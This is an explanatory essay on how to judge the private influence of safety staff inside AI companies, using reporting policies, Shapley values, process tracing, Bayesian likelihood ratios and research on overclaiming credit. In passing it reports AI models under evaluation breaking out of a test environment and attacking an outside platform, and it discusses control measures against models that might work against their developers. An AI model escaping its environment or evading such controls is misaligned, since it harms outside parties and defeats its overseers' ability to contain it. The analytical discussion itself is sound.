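# How to judge quiet insider influence by safety staff at AI companies

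## What quiet influence is and why it leaves so little to see

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff to find out how those systems could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. These staff test models before release, study how to make models behave as their developers intend, build monitoring tools and draft the rules the company sets for itself. Few of them can stop anything on their own authority, so when they think the company is about to make a mistake, they have to persuade someone who can. They mostly do this in private, through memos, review meetings or talks with managers. Quiet influence means changing an organisation's decisions through private, internal means, with no public statement of who argued for what.

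The decisions that safety staff might influence range from whether to train a model at all to the wording of a policy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of the report, some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed. OpenAI replied that it had introduced safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it had delayed one recent model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, to strengthen security. Readers of the story cannot check whether an employee's argument led to the new requirements or the delay.

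OpenAI has published an unusually full account of how its staff can raise concerns internally. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), employees should normally raise safety concerns during ordinary work on research, products and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line that Compliance manages. Compliance then consults specialists and may refer the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reported that when OpenAI first set up the advisory group, the chief executive appointed its members for year-long terms. The members therefore owed their positions to the person whose plans a concern might disrupt.

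In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), the organisation researchers Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called people in this position "tempered radicals". They defined them as people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause, community or ideology "fundamentally different from, and possibly at odds with" its dominant culture. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995) on "Tempered radicalism"*, points out that "tempered" has several senses: moderate, toughened like steel, and having a temper. The concept fits AI companies closely but not exactly. Meyerson and Scully were thinking of people such as a feminist executive in a conventional firm, whereas OpenAI calls raising safety concerns a core part of its mission and culture, so a safety researcher there can cite the company's own words when raising them. The concept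 best suits someone who thinks the danger is much greater than the leadership does, such as an employee who wants training to stop but continues to work at the company.

### Three meanings of success

People who say influence "works" tend to conflate three results. A safety researcher can be heard, meaning that whoever decides has considered the argument. The researcher can also change the decision, so that the company does something it would not otherwise have done. Finally, the researcher can lower the risk, making serious harm less likely.

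OpenAI's policy promises staff only a hearing. When someone escalates a safety concern, the stated goal is to determine whether the right decision makers are acting on sufficient information. The reviewers may conclude that they already are, and OpenAI reminds its staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That rule is reasonable for a company whose experts disagree in good faith, but it also means that the process can work as designed without changing anything.

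Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 shows that leaders can hear an insider's view without changing their decisions. Leike had run the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he left, he said he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). The leadership almost certainly knew his view, and by his account, the priorities did not change. But his parting statement gives only one side, and smaller decisions may have gone his way that he had no reason to mention.

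A changed decision can also leave the danger in place. A researcher might persuade the company not to release a model, while the company keeps testing it and using it internally. This prevents the public from misusing the model, which is a real gain, but little has improved if the researcher feared that the model would escape its developers' control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's concession to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had already found this out in 2026, when models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without needing to be released first.

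Most quiet influence is smaller than withholding a model, which makes its effect on risk even harder to judge. Small changes, such as an extra test or a stricter default, may add up to a larger one, or the next reorganisation may undo them. In 2024, Scully and four colleagues reviewed the research on insiders who press for social change, in a paper described in the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*. According to the University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within*, one of the questions they left for future research is whether small wins add up to bigger ones or fade over time. So even a complete list of the decisions a safety team had changed would not establish how much the team had reduced risk.

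### Why the records are missing

The most obvious reason no such list is public is that employees have agreed to keep quiet. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, along with taking documents out of the company's systems, unless the law protects the act. Staff can still report to regulators and other authorities, but those reports are not public records. The restrictions also extend to ordinary research. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Miles Brundage, who led a team that prepared OpenAI and society for very advanced AI, had left and written that the company increasingly restricted what he could say in published work. Earlier that year, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's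 *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave. That would be expected if the complaint was true, but also if they had little to tell.

Inside the company a record often does exist. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern that reaches it, but shares the information on a strict need-to-know basis, and an anonymous report has no name attached. An employee may have good reason to leave the name off. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. (The figure does not show that internal reporting is the riskier choice, since most people may simply try it first.)

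Attorney-client privilege can hide more of the record, because it lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, even from a court. AIWI found no promise in OpenAI's policy not to invoke privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. It also found no performance figures for the reporting system and no commitment to publish any. AIWI still rated the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company; xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one by January 2026.

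Influencers also prefer not to create some records, because an idea travels further inside a company when the person with power thinks of it as his own. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a short paper on women who change their workplaces from within, describes Jennifer Donaldson, a senior manager whose male colleagues turned every meeting into a shouting match. She told them she would not waste her time there unless people listened to each other. The company's president thanked her and promised to take personal responsibility for running better meetings. Anyone who looked into the improvement later would have found that the president had reformed his meetings. Other women in the paper concentrated on getting an issue onto the agenda so that colleagues could "share the heat", and some who brought about changes would deny being agents of change.

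An insider's wording can hide their motive as well as their authorship. Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, advises insiders to frame what they want in language that those in power already accept, and mentions an employee of an automotive technology company who argued for green technology on long-term financial grounds. A safety researcher who wants a launch delayed for fear of catastrophe might likewise write a memo about reputation or a customer's security requirements, which a later reader would take for commercial advice. A paper trail that shows no safety influence is therefore weak evidence either way, because an insider who was good at quiet influence can leave the same records as one who achieved nothing.

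Even full access to every file would not show which harms safety staff prevented, because those harms never happened. For example, Anthropic delayed pretraining a model to improve security. If nobody steals that model, the delay may have stopped a theft, or there may never have been a thief. The company would see the same result either way. A failure of safety work, by contrast, sometimes leaves evidence such as a date, a victim and an investigation.

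### What insiders, funders and outside observers can see

The person who wrote the memo has the best view of its influence, though a partial one. She knows what she argued, to whom, and what the company did next. She may not know what else the decision maker read that week, or whether a competitor's launch had already settled the matter. Companies also divide up information on purpose. In an update on its safety and security practices, OpenAI said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation". She still has to decide whether to stay or work somewhere else, and whether to push harder next time or take the concern to the board's committee.

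Philanthropic funders are further removed from this work. Employers pay the safety staff, but donors can pay for training that leads people into these jobs and for outside research that insiders might use. To decide whether the next grant would do more good here than elsewhere, a donor has to rely mainly on what grantees and their contacts are willing to say, and the contacts' employers may limit what they share. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, talks to company researchers all the time. He reports that those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of.

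Journalists, regulators and the public see outcomes such as a release, a delay, a new policy or a resignation. They want to know whether the company will stop when it ought to, and whether that depends on a few people who might leave. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cyberattack abilities had reached a level the company calls critical. Days earlier, according to the Financial Times, it had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the company had not said who decided to slow the model. The staff may have argued for the slowdown, or a formal gate, a written threshold that a model must pass, may have required it without any argument.

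Shlegeris has tried to estimate how much better informed an insider is. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post that he drafted and a colleague substantially edited, he compares a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise know some months from now. He asks how many months ahead the ball would have to see for the two to be equally useful in making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he says he is not very sure of the result and would like someone to run a proper survey. His estimate is relative to what he already knows, which includes semi-public information and rumour that most people do not hear, so an ordinary observer would be further behind insiders.

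The estimate of two and a half months is one researcher's guess, and it averages over very different kinds of knowledge. Secrets about what models can do tend to come out when the models are released, as GPT-4 was about seven months after OpenAI finished pretraining it. Shlegeris thinks insiders have their most important advantage in knowledge of safety work and corporate attitudes, including which people are trustworthy and how they respond to evidence that a model is misbehaving. This kind of knowledge includes who persuaded whom, much of which never comes out. After two and a half months, an outsider will probably have caught up on the models but may know no more about the meeting than before. Companies also restrict some information internally, but Shlegeris thinks a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.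 He expects the leading company to become more opaque if it gets well ahead of its rivals, because it would be under less pressure to release what it builds.

### When the staff are few

The question is most pressing at companies with very few safety staff. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a company that is in a hurry and pays lip service to the risks of AI. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that its models might work against their developers, but they have little political capital. They can gather evidence of danger, install safeguards and do research only as long as letting them continue is easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources (he imagines 3 percent of the company's computing power) and stay out of colleagues' way, because colleagues will roll back whatever slows them down. Shlegeris believes that ten thoughtful people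 could still reduce the risk substantially, perhaps without changing any of the leadership's decisions.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone's work undisturbed. He allowed a partial exception for monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact. He also thought the team's likely share of computing power was closer to 0.3 percent, and doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much. Others warned that the company might isolate the team from other staff, or learn to stop hiring such people.

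This is a disagreement about facts, and a good record of what small safety teams have achieved would help a lot to settle it. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, and thinks one more person matters much less at Anthropic, where many would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. If the sceptics are right, some of the people who take that advice are wasting their time. Those who do leave provide less evidence than one might hope. Shlegeris says that most of the leavers he has spoken to never criticised their company directly, while another commenter counted about six who publicly called OpenAI reckless when they left. Shlegeris also says that the safeguards that last at a company with very few safety staff are the ones that bother nobody. Those safeguards are also the least likely to leave evidence such as complaints, arguments or meeting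 minutes.

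## Causal theory: what it takes to show that someone made a difference

Suppose that an AI company plans to release a model on 1 March and releases it six weeks late. In January, one of its older models caused an incident that newspapers reported. On 1 February, a regulator wrote to ask what the company was doing to prevent another. On 3 February, a safety researcher sent the head of product a memo asking for more security tests before the launch, and on 12 February the company moved the date. The researcher believes that her memo delayed the launch. This case is fictional, but outsiders faced much the same puzzle with OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026.

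To find out whether she is right, we have to establish that the memo played a part in the decision, and then work out how much of the delay to credit to it. The second problem is easier to explain first, because it is only arithmetic once we assume how the company would have reacted to each event.

### Sharing out six weeks

The usual measure of what someone achieved is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person or action. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, expresses it as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. Here we can count value in weeks of delay, leaving aside whether the delay made anyone safer.

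Suppose first that the company would not have delayed the model if any one of the three events had been missing. The memo's counterfactual impact is then the full six weeks. The same is true of the letter and the incident. The researcher and the regulator can each truthfully claim the whole delay, and a journalist could attribute all of it to the incident. The three claims add up to eighteen weeks for a six-week delay.

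If any one of the events would have been enough to delay the launch, it would have slipped even without the memo, so the memo's counterfactual impact is zero. The same is true of the letter and the incident. By this measure, nothing made a difference, even though the launch was six weeks late. This is called overdetermination, where a result has several causes, each enough to produce it alone. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither counts as having contributed anything. He also gives a harmful case, in which ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model. The first release does all the damage, but each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway.

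Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit for a joint result by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Three causes can join in six orders. For each order, we add the causes one at a time and credit the six weeks to whichever cause tips the company into delaying. The table shows the tipping cause in the two cases above and in a third, where the incident was necessary but not enough. In that case, the incident made the company willing to consider a delay, and either the memo or the letter could then bring one about.

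| Order of joining | All three necessary | Any one enough | Incident plus memo or letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo, incident, letter | Letter | Memo | Incident |
| Memo, letter, incident | Incident | Memo | Incident |
| Incident, memo, letter | Letter | Incident | Memo |
| Incident, letter, memo | Memo | Incident | Letter |
| Letter, memo, incident | Incident | Letter | Incident |
| Letter, incident, memo | Memo | Letter | Incident |
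| **Memo's share** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Incident's share** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Letter's share** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If all three causes are necessary, the last one to join decides the outcome, and if any one is enough, the first one does. In both cases, each cause decides the outcome in two of the six possible orders, so it gets credit for two weeks. In the third case, the incident decides the outcome in four orders and gets four weeks, while the memo and the letter get one week each. Counterfactual impact would give the incident all six weeks and the memo and the letter none, because either one could have replaced the other.

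The shares always add up to the actual delay, and causes in the same position get the same share. The order of events doesn't affect the shares, which matters here because the researcher wrote last. She might treat the incident as background, ask what her memo added, and claim everything that followed. Sempere describes the same temptation in an imaginary vaccination campaign. If a government has built clinics that few people use, a charity that sends out reminders can claim all the extra vaccinations, but the government could claim the same vaccinations if it had built the clinics after the charity was ready.

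This makes the Shapley value useful to a donor who supports several groups that all take credit for one policy. It is much less useful to the researcher deciding whether to write another memo. The memo's share is a third both when all three causes were necessary and when any one was enough. But if all three were necessary, the whole six weeks would have been lost without the memo, while if any one was enough, she could have worked on something else instead of writing it and lost none of them.

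Sempere answers that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. He imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. If both choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, so it looks better to each of them than a separate project, but they produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so comparing Shapley values leads them to the better choice. However, this assumes that neither has paid yet. Once Bob has put his money into the joint project, Alice does more good by joining him, but a simple comparison of Shapley values would lead her to choose the separate project. A researcher who writes after the regulator is usually in the same position as Alice after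 Bob has paid.

The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. Sempere found that an imaginary charity's cost-effectiveness relative to the Indian government changed when he counted the government as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary. Likewise, if two researchers wrote the memo and neither could have done it alone, then in the case where everything was necessary, there are four parties with a quarter each. The safety staff's combined share rises from a third to a half, although nothing about the launch has changed.

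The biggest limitation of the Shapley value is that calculating it requires knowing how the company would have behaved under every combination of memo, incident and letter. Only one of the eight combinations, counting the one with none of them, actually happened. Someone who disagrees with the researcher about her influence will usually disagree about what the company would have done under the other seven, and the Shapley value provides no way to settle that.

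### Who else would have written the memo

Even if the memo made a difference, its author may not have, because someone else in her job might have written it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) illustrates this with a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her impact is fewer than a hundred lives saved.

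80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published the piece mainly to correct its earlier advice. It had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero because someone else would have done it, and it apologised for perhaps discouraging people from taking valuable jobs. The argument shows only that the impact is lower than it looks, not how much lower. The employer might have found nobody else at that salary, or the next candidate might have been much worse. The displaced candidate may also do something useful elsewhere, and the person who took the job then deserves some credit for that. A forum post, *replaceability with differing priorities*, adds that displaced candidates may have quite different priorities from the person who took the job. A safety researcher who beats a rival to a job may therefore mostly be helping whatever cause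 the rival turns to next.

How much difference the researcher made with the memo depends on whether a replacement would have noticed the same problem in time and been as persuasive. If there was a 50 percent chance of that, the researcher's expected impact is half of the memo's impact. The chance is probably lowest at companies with very few safety staff, which fits Shlegeris's advice against leaving those companies.

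Donors who pay to train safety researchers face the same problem one step earlier. Sempere imagines three equally qualified people, with nothing else to do, applying for a job that produces 100 units of good. None of the applicants has any counterfactual impact, since either of the others could fill the job. Each applicant's Shapley value is 8.33, and the organisation's is 75. A donor who trains a fourth applicant, no better than the rest, adds nothing to what the job produces. The donor would do better to train people the company could not otherwise find, or to help create another job.

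### Looking for traces

So far we have assumed that we know how the company would have reacted. In practice, somebody has to find out whether the memo had any effect, and nobody can observe what the company would have done in February without it. Befani (2016), in *clearing the fog*, argued that too many factors affect policy change for a comparison of outcomes with and without an intervention to work. She recommended asking whether a clearly defined process of change took place. Political scientists call this process tracing. They test a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence they would expect to find if each rival explanation were true. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, used a version of this method to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

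The researcher first has to make the claim specific enough to test. Suppose the claim is that the head of product read the memo before the decision, took its argument to the launch review, and persuaded the others to move the date so that the company could run the tests. The rival account is that the company moved the date because of the incident, the letter or something else, and the memo played no part. The researcher's claim allows that the incident may also have mattered. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), David Collier credits Sherry Zaks with pointing out that rival explanations are often compatible. Proof that the incident alarmed the board would therefore not rule out that the memo had an effect.

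Collier sets out four kinds of test, building on Stephen Van Evera's 1997 work. The tests differ in whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is found dead.

A straw in the wind makes a claim slightly more or less plausible without confirming it or ruling it out. For instance, the head of product is a little more likely to invite the researcher to the launch review if the memo impressed her, but she may simply want a security expert in the room. Collier puts a famous clue from detective fiction, the dog that did nothing in the night, in this category. The dog's silence suggests that it knew whoever came to the stable, perhaps the trainer, but does not show that the trainer took the horse. Several straws in the wind that point the same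 way can still add up to substantial evidence.

A hoop test is one that the claim has to pass. The researcher sent her memo on 3 February, so if the company had already decided by 2 February to delay the launch, the memo cannot have caused the delay. Passing proves little, because many memos that change nothing also arrive before a decision. The memo may also only seem to pass, because executives may have made up their minds a week before they recorded anything. And if the researcher had already persuaded them over lunch in January, the memo could fail the test even though she had influenced the decision.

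The reappearance of a distinctive detail from the memo would be a smoking gun if it were hard to explain any other way. Suppose she proposed delaying the launch until the model had failed a particular network-intrusion exercise twenty times in a row, and the company then announced a delay with the same condition. This would strongly support her claim, though its absence would have weakened the claim only modestly, since the company could have accepted her argument and explained the delay in vaguer terms. The strength of the evidence depends on how unusual the criterion was. Twenty runs of that exercise would be weak evidence if every security team in the industry used the same standard. Collier makes the same point about a surgical knife that Holmes finds with the dead trainer, which proves that the man meant to harm the horse if such a knife is extraordinary, but is only another straw in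 the wind if it is a bit odd.

A doubly decisive test would confirm the claim and eliminate its rivals. The minutes of two meetings might provide one. At the first, executives discussed the incident and the regulator's letter and kept the March date. At the second, the memo was the only new item, and they moved the date because of it. The minutes would also show that the incident and the letter were not enough without the memo. Collier notes that such tests are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests together can sometimes achieve the same result. Holmes eliminates two human suspects with hoop tests and is left with the horse, which kicked the trainer when he tried to injure it. An investigator could similarly rule out the letter if it reached the executives only after they had decided. But elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete, and a launch can be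 delayed by a shortage of computing power or a bug that nobody outside the engineering team heard about.

Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, recommends that evaluators imagine such evidence before they collect any. They should ask what they would "love to see" in a document or interview because it would confirm the theory, and what they would "hate not to see" because its absence would rule the theory out. But people in her workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns, which helped convince her that the method needed explicit probabilities.

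### How much each piece of evidence is worth

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, go further and think the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence supports a claim to a greater or lesser degree. The likelihood ratio measures that degree. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

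Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, a well-informed observer gives the researcher's claim a probability of 0.2, which is odds of one to four, or 0.25. The table adds three pieces of evidence in turn. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if the memo played a part | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
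| None yet | | | | 0.20 |
| The researcher says that her memo worked | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Her criterion reappears in the company's stated reason | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.83 |
| The company never mentions the memo in public | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The researcher's own testimony doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 0.33. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular person made a particular claim, and then asking how likely she would be to make it if it were false. That probability is 0.4 in this example, because she sent a memo, saw the date move and might sincerely connect the two. The reappearing criterion multiplies the odds by ten, from 0.5 to 5, raising the probability to 0.83.

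The company's silence only slightly lowers the probability that the memo worked, from 0.833 to 0.826. If silence were the only evidence, it would lower the original probability from 0.20 to 0.19. Companies rarely name the employee who persuaded them to do something, so an outsider should expect silence whether or not the memo worked. Silence would be stronger evidence if companies usually named that employee.

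Repetition can be more misleading than silence. Suppose the researcher tells a friend, a donor, a journalist and later two former colleagues that her memo delayed the launch. Someone who hears all five accounts and doubles the odds each time will reach a probability of 0.89, higher than her testimony and the reappearing criterion together justified. But once she has told the story, she is likely to repeat it whether it is true or false, so the later accounts have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the probability should stay at about 0.33. Fairfield and Charman's rule is that one must judge each piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. The rule also applies to a colleague who repeats what he heard from her, though he can offer new evidence if he was in the room when the executives decided.

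Fairfield and Charman applied their method to a real claim of political influence. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy that benefited the rich, and the right-wing opposition accepted the change after resisting it for years. Fairfield argued that the president had shamed the opposition by linking the subsidy to inequality, just after the opposition's candidate had complained about inequality in an election campaign. The former president told her that the subsidy would never have gone if he had not taken the candidate at his word. A finance ministry official gave a similar account. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, because the men had probably discussed the matter and come to share a view of it. They recognised that the story made the government look good, but they trusted the informants and judged the evidence ten times as likely if the story was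 true.

That is generous for politicians describing their own success. If we trusted the safety researcher as much, her word alone would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.71. But a reader who disagrees can see which number to change, which Fairfield and Charman consider one of the main benefits of writing the numbers down.

They also suggest measuring evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, and a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand. By that standard, the reappearing criterion is much too weak to be a smoking gun. It would qualify only if the company had no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of choosing it without the memo. The company's silence provides about a quarter of a decibel of evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good thought that people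 could not reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel.

The final figure of 0.83 depends heavily on guesses. With the same evidence, someone who began at 0.05 would end at 0.50, and someone who began at 0.5 would end at 0.95. No one outside the companies knows how often memos like this one succeed, so neither starting point is unreasonable. The figure of 0.05 for the reappearing criterion is just as disputable, because it averages over several rival explanations. If the regulator had asked for the same twenty runs in its letter, the company might well have adopted them without the memo, and the likelihood ratio could be 1 instead of 10. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise comparing a claim with specific rivals one by one. They also warn that numbers can make vague judgements look more precise than they are. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022)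 thinks the underlying logic is worth learning even for people who never assign explicit probabilities.

Even if the 0.83 is reliable, it is the probability that the memo played a part, not the probability that it made a difference. The company might have decided on a delay after the incident and then borrowed the researcher's criterion because it needed one. Suppose that, if the memo played a part, there is an even chance that the launch would have slipped by six weeks without it. The memo's expected counterfactual impact is then 0.83 times 0.5 times six weeks, or about two and a half weeks. Tracing the process, as Befani recommends, can establish the first probability quite well. It helps with the second only if there is evidence of what the executives meant to do before they read the memo, and that evidence is usually confidential.

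### Can a claim of quiet influence be wrong?

A sceptic might reply that claims of quiet influence fit every outcome, so they cannot be tested and nobody should believe them. If the launch slips, the safety staff take the credit. If it goes ahead, they say that they improved the safeguards, or that things would have been worse without them. If nobody mentions them, they say they were discreet.

The objection is right about a claim in that form. If each outcome is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, every likelihood ratio is 1, and no evidence can lower the claim's probability. No evidence can raise it either, so the staff cannot cite the delayed launch as support. Milder vagueness also weakens the support a claim can get from evidence. One rival explanation for the Chilean reform was that the opposition's supporters gradually came to own fewer of the assets that qualified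 for the subsidy. This could have led to reform in any of several years, whereas Fairfield's explanation implied 2005. Because the reform came that year, Fairfield and Charman gave hers a small advantage, a likelihood ratio of 2.

The researcher can make her claim testable by recording a prediction before she sends the memo. She could write that if the memo works, the company will adopt the twenty-run criterion by 1 March, and that she will otherwise count it as a probable failure. Using the same likelihoods as before and ignoring her testimony, the probability of her claim rises from 0.2 to 0.71 if the criterion appears and falls to 0.12 if it does not. The fall is smaller because a successful memo would lead to the criterion only half the time. For a failed prediction to lower the probability further, she would have to predict something that a successful memo would almost certainly bring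 about, such as a discussion of the tests at the launch review.

Writing the prediction down early also stops her from choosing the best match afterwards. Suppose her memo contained twenty recommendations, and the company had a 5 percent chance of adopting each one for its own reasons. If these chances were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that the company would adopt at least one without her influence. A match picked out later would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, compared with 10 for a criterion she had named in advance.

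She could still cheat without meaning to. If she has already heard that the head of product favours a delay, her forecast of a delay will come true whatever she writes in the memo. She should also record what she thinks the company will do if she stays silent, ideally before she discusses the memo with anyone who will take part in the decision. One forecast proves little, but a series of them over several years would be much better evidence, provided that she keeps the ones that turn out wrong. Staff would need to store these forecasts without breaching confidentiality, but there are practical ways to do that.

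Some influence works too slowly to be tested by a deadline. A researcher may feel that five years of conversations have made the executives more cautious, but be unable to name a decision she changed. She could still predict that the head of product will ask for the security results at the next launch review before anyone from the safety team brings them up. If she cannot think of anything she would expect to go differently because of those conversations, the sceptic's objection applies to her, and her claim gives a donor no reason to rate her influence more highly.

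## Experiments on how people judge their own influence

In the fictional case of the delayed launch, the researcher's claim that her memo had worked doubled the estimated odds that it had. That figure was a guess, and experiments on how people judge their own contributions can partly inform it. None of the experiments involved staff at an AI company or a decision with comparable stakes. The participants were mostly spouses, students, academics and museum visitors, who judged things like housework, study groups and requests to borrow a phone. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of people's mistakes than of how large those mistakes would be in a safety team.

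People claim too much credit for joint work, but they also underestimate how often others will agree to their requests.

### Claims that add up to more than 100 percent

In 1979 the psychologists Ross and Sicoly asked married couples how much of various household activities, such as making breakfast and shopping, each spouse was responsible for. The two spouses' claimed shares added up to more than 100 percent, a pattern known as overclaiming. According to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017), a review of research on the subject, the average total was only 103 percent. The spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, which suggests that vanity was not the only cause. People see everything they do themselves but miss much of what others do, so their own work comes to mind more easily.

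If people overclaim because they overlook others' work, they should overclaim more in larger groups, where there is more to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley (2016) tested this in four studies in *Many hands make overlooked work*. In the cleanest one, they randomly assigned 339 visitors to a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each visitor squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter as many times as possible in a minute, then estimated their percentage of the team's total. The claims added up to 104 percent in the teams of three and 114 percent in the teams of six. In the six-person teams whose members estimated only their own share, the total was 122.8 percent, so the average member claimed about 20 percent of the squeezes, when the average true share was just under 17.

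The totals were higher where nobody could count the contributions. Schroeder and colleagues also studied 699 MBA students, according to PsyPost, who worked in groups. In groups of eight or more, the shares that members claimed added up to over 140 percent on average. The researchers had not chosen the group sizes, so something else about the larger groups might explain part of this. In another study, they asked 1,962 online panellists to remember a group they had worked in. Those who recalled a large group and estimated only their own share gave answers equivalent to a total of nearly 236 percent. This figure is harder to interpret because each panellist recalled a different group. If people tend to remember groups in which they did most of the work, some of the large claims may be accurate.

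Contributions to safety work can't be counted directly, so the MBA groups are probably a better comparison than the handgrip teams. Cutting every claim by about 29 percent would bring a total of 140 percent down to 100. That correction is small compared with the disagreement over whether to give the researcher's claim a starting probability of 0.05 or 0.5. It also assumes that everyone claiming a share contributed something, which is often disputed.

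### People who advise or supervise

Safety staff often advise on decisions that other people make, and people in such supporting roles seem to misjudge their influence more badly. Schroeder describes experiments in which teams of workers searched for words in a puzzle. Some teams had a manager, who might encourage the workers or pass the puzzle between them, and others had an observer, who only watched. Afterwards, each person estimated how many words the team had found and how many it would have found without that person, in effect estimating their own counterfactual impact.

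In three of the experiments, teams with managers found roughly as many words as teams with observers, but the managers believed that their teams would have done significantly worse without them. Managers whom the researchers had secretly told to hinder their teams, for example by calling out words that were not in the puzzle, overestimated their harmful effect to a similar degree, so self-flattery alone does not explain the error.

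Managers judged themselves more accurately when they could help find words. By analogy, a safety engineer who built a monitoring tool may judge her influence more realistically than a colleague who spent the year discussing launch policy in meetings. The colleague may still have achieved more, but his own estimate is weaker evidence of it.

The workers gave the managers less credit than the managers gave themselves. When the researchers showed workers a video of the managers planning before the game, the workers gave them more credit, but still less than the managers claimed. An executive who never saw a safety team prepare its case may likewise underrate the team, so his account is not a neutral check on the team's own.

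People can also think better of work because they supervised it. Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998), in *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, tested this with 282 MBA students. As Buell (1997) describes the experiment, the students expected to play either managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but all of them played managers. The finished advertisement was the same whatever their involvement, but the more involved and in control the students felt, the more highly they rated it, their own managerial ability and the subordinate. People who had taken no part also rated the advertisement more highly when they believed a supervisor had exercised more control over it. Both effects shrank when the researchers spoke of team leaders and team members instead of supervisors and subordinates.

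This matters for distinguishing between changing a decision and lowering the risk. Staff who spent weeks reviewing a model may think it safer than they would have if someone else had done the review, and outsiders may feel reassured because a review took place. Sometimes they will be right, since a safety review can find real faults. Judging whether a particular review did so requires asking what the company changed as a result.

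### Requests that succeed more often than people expect

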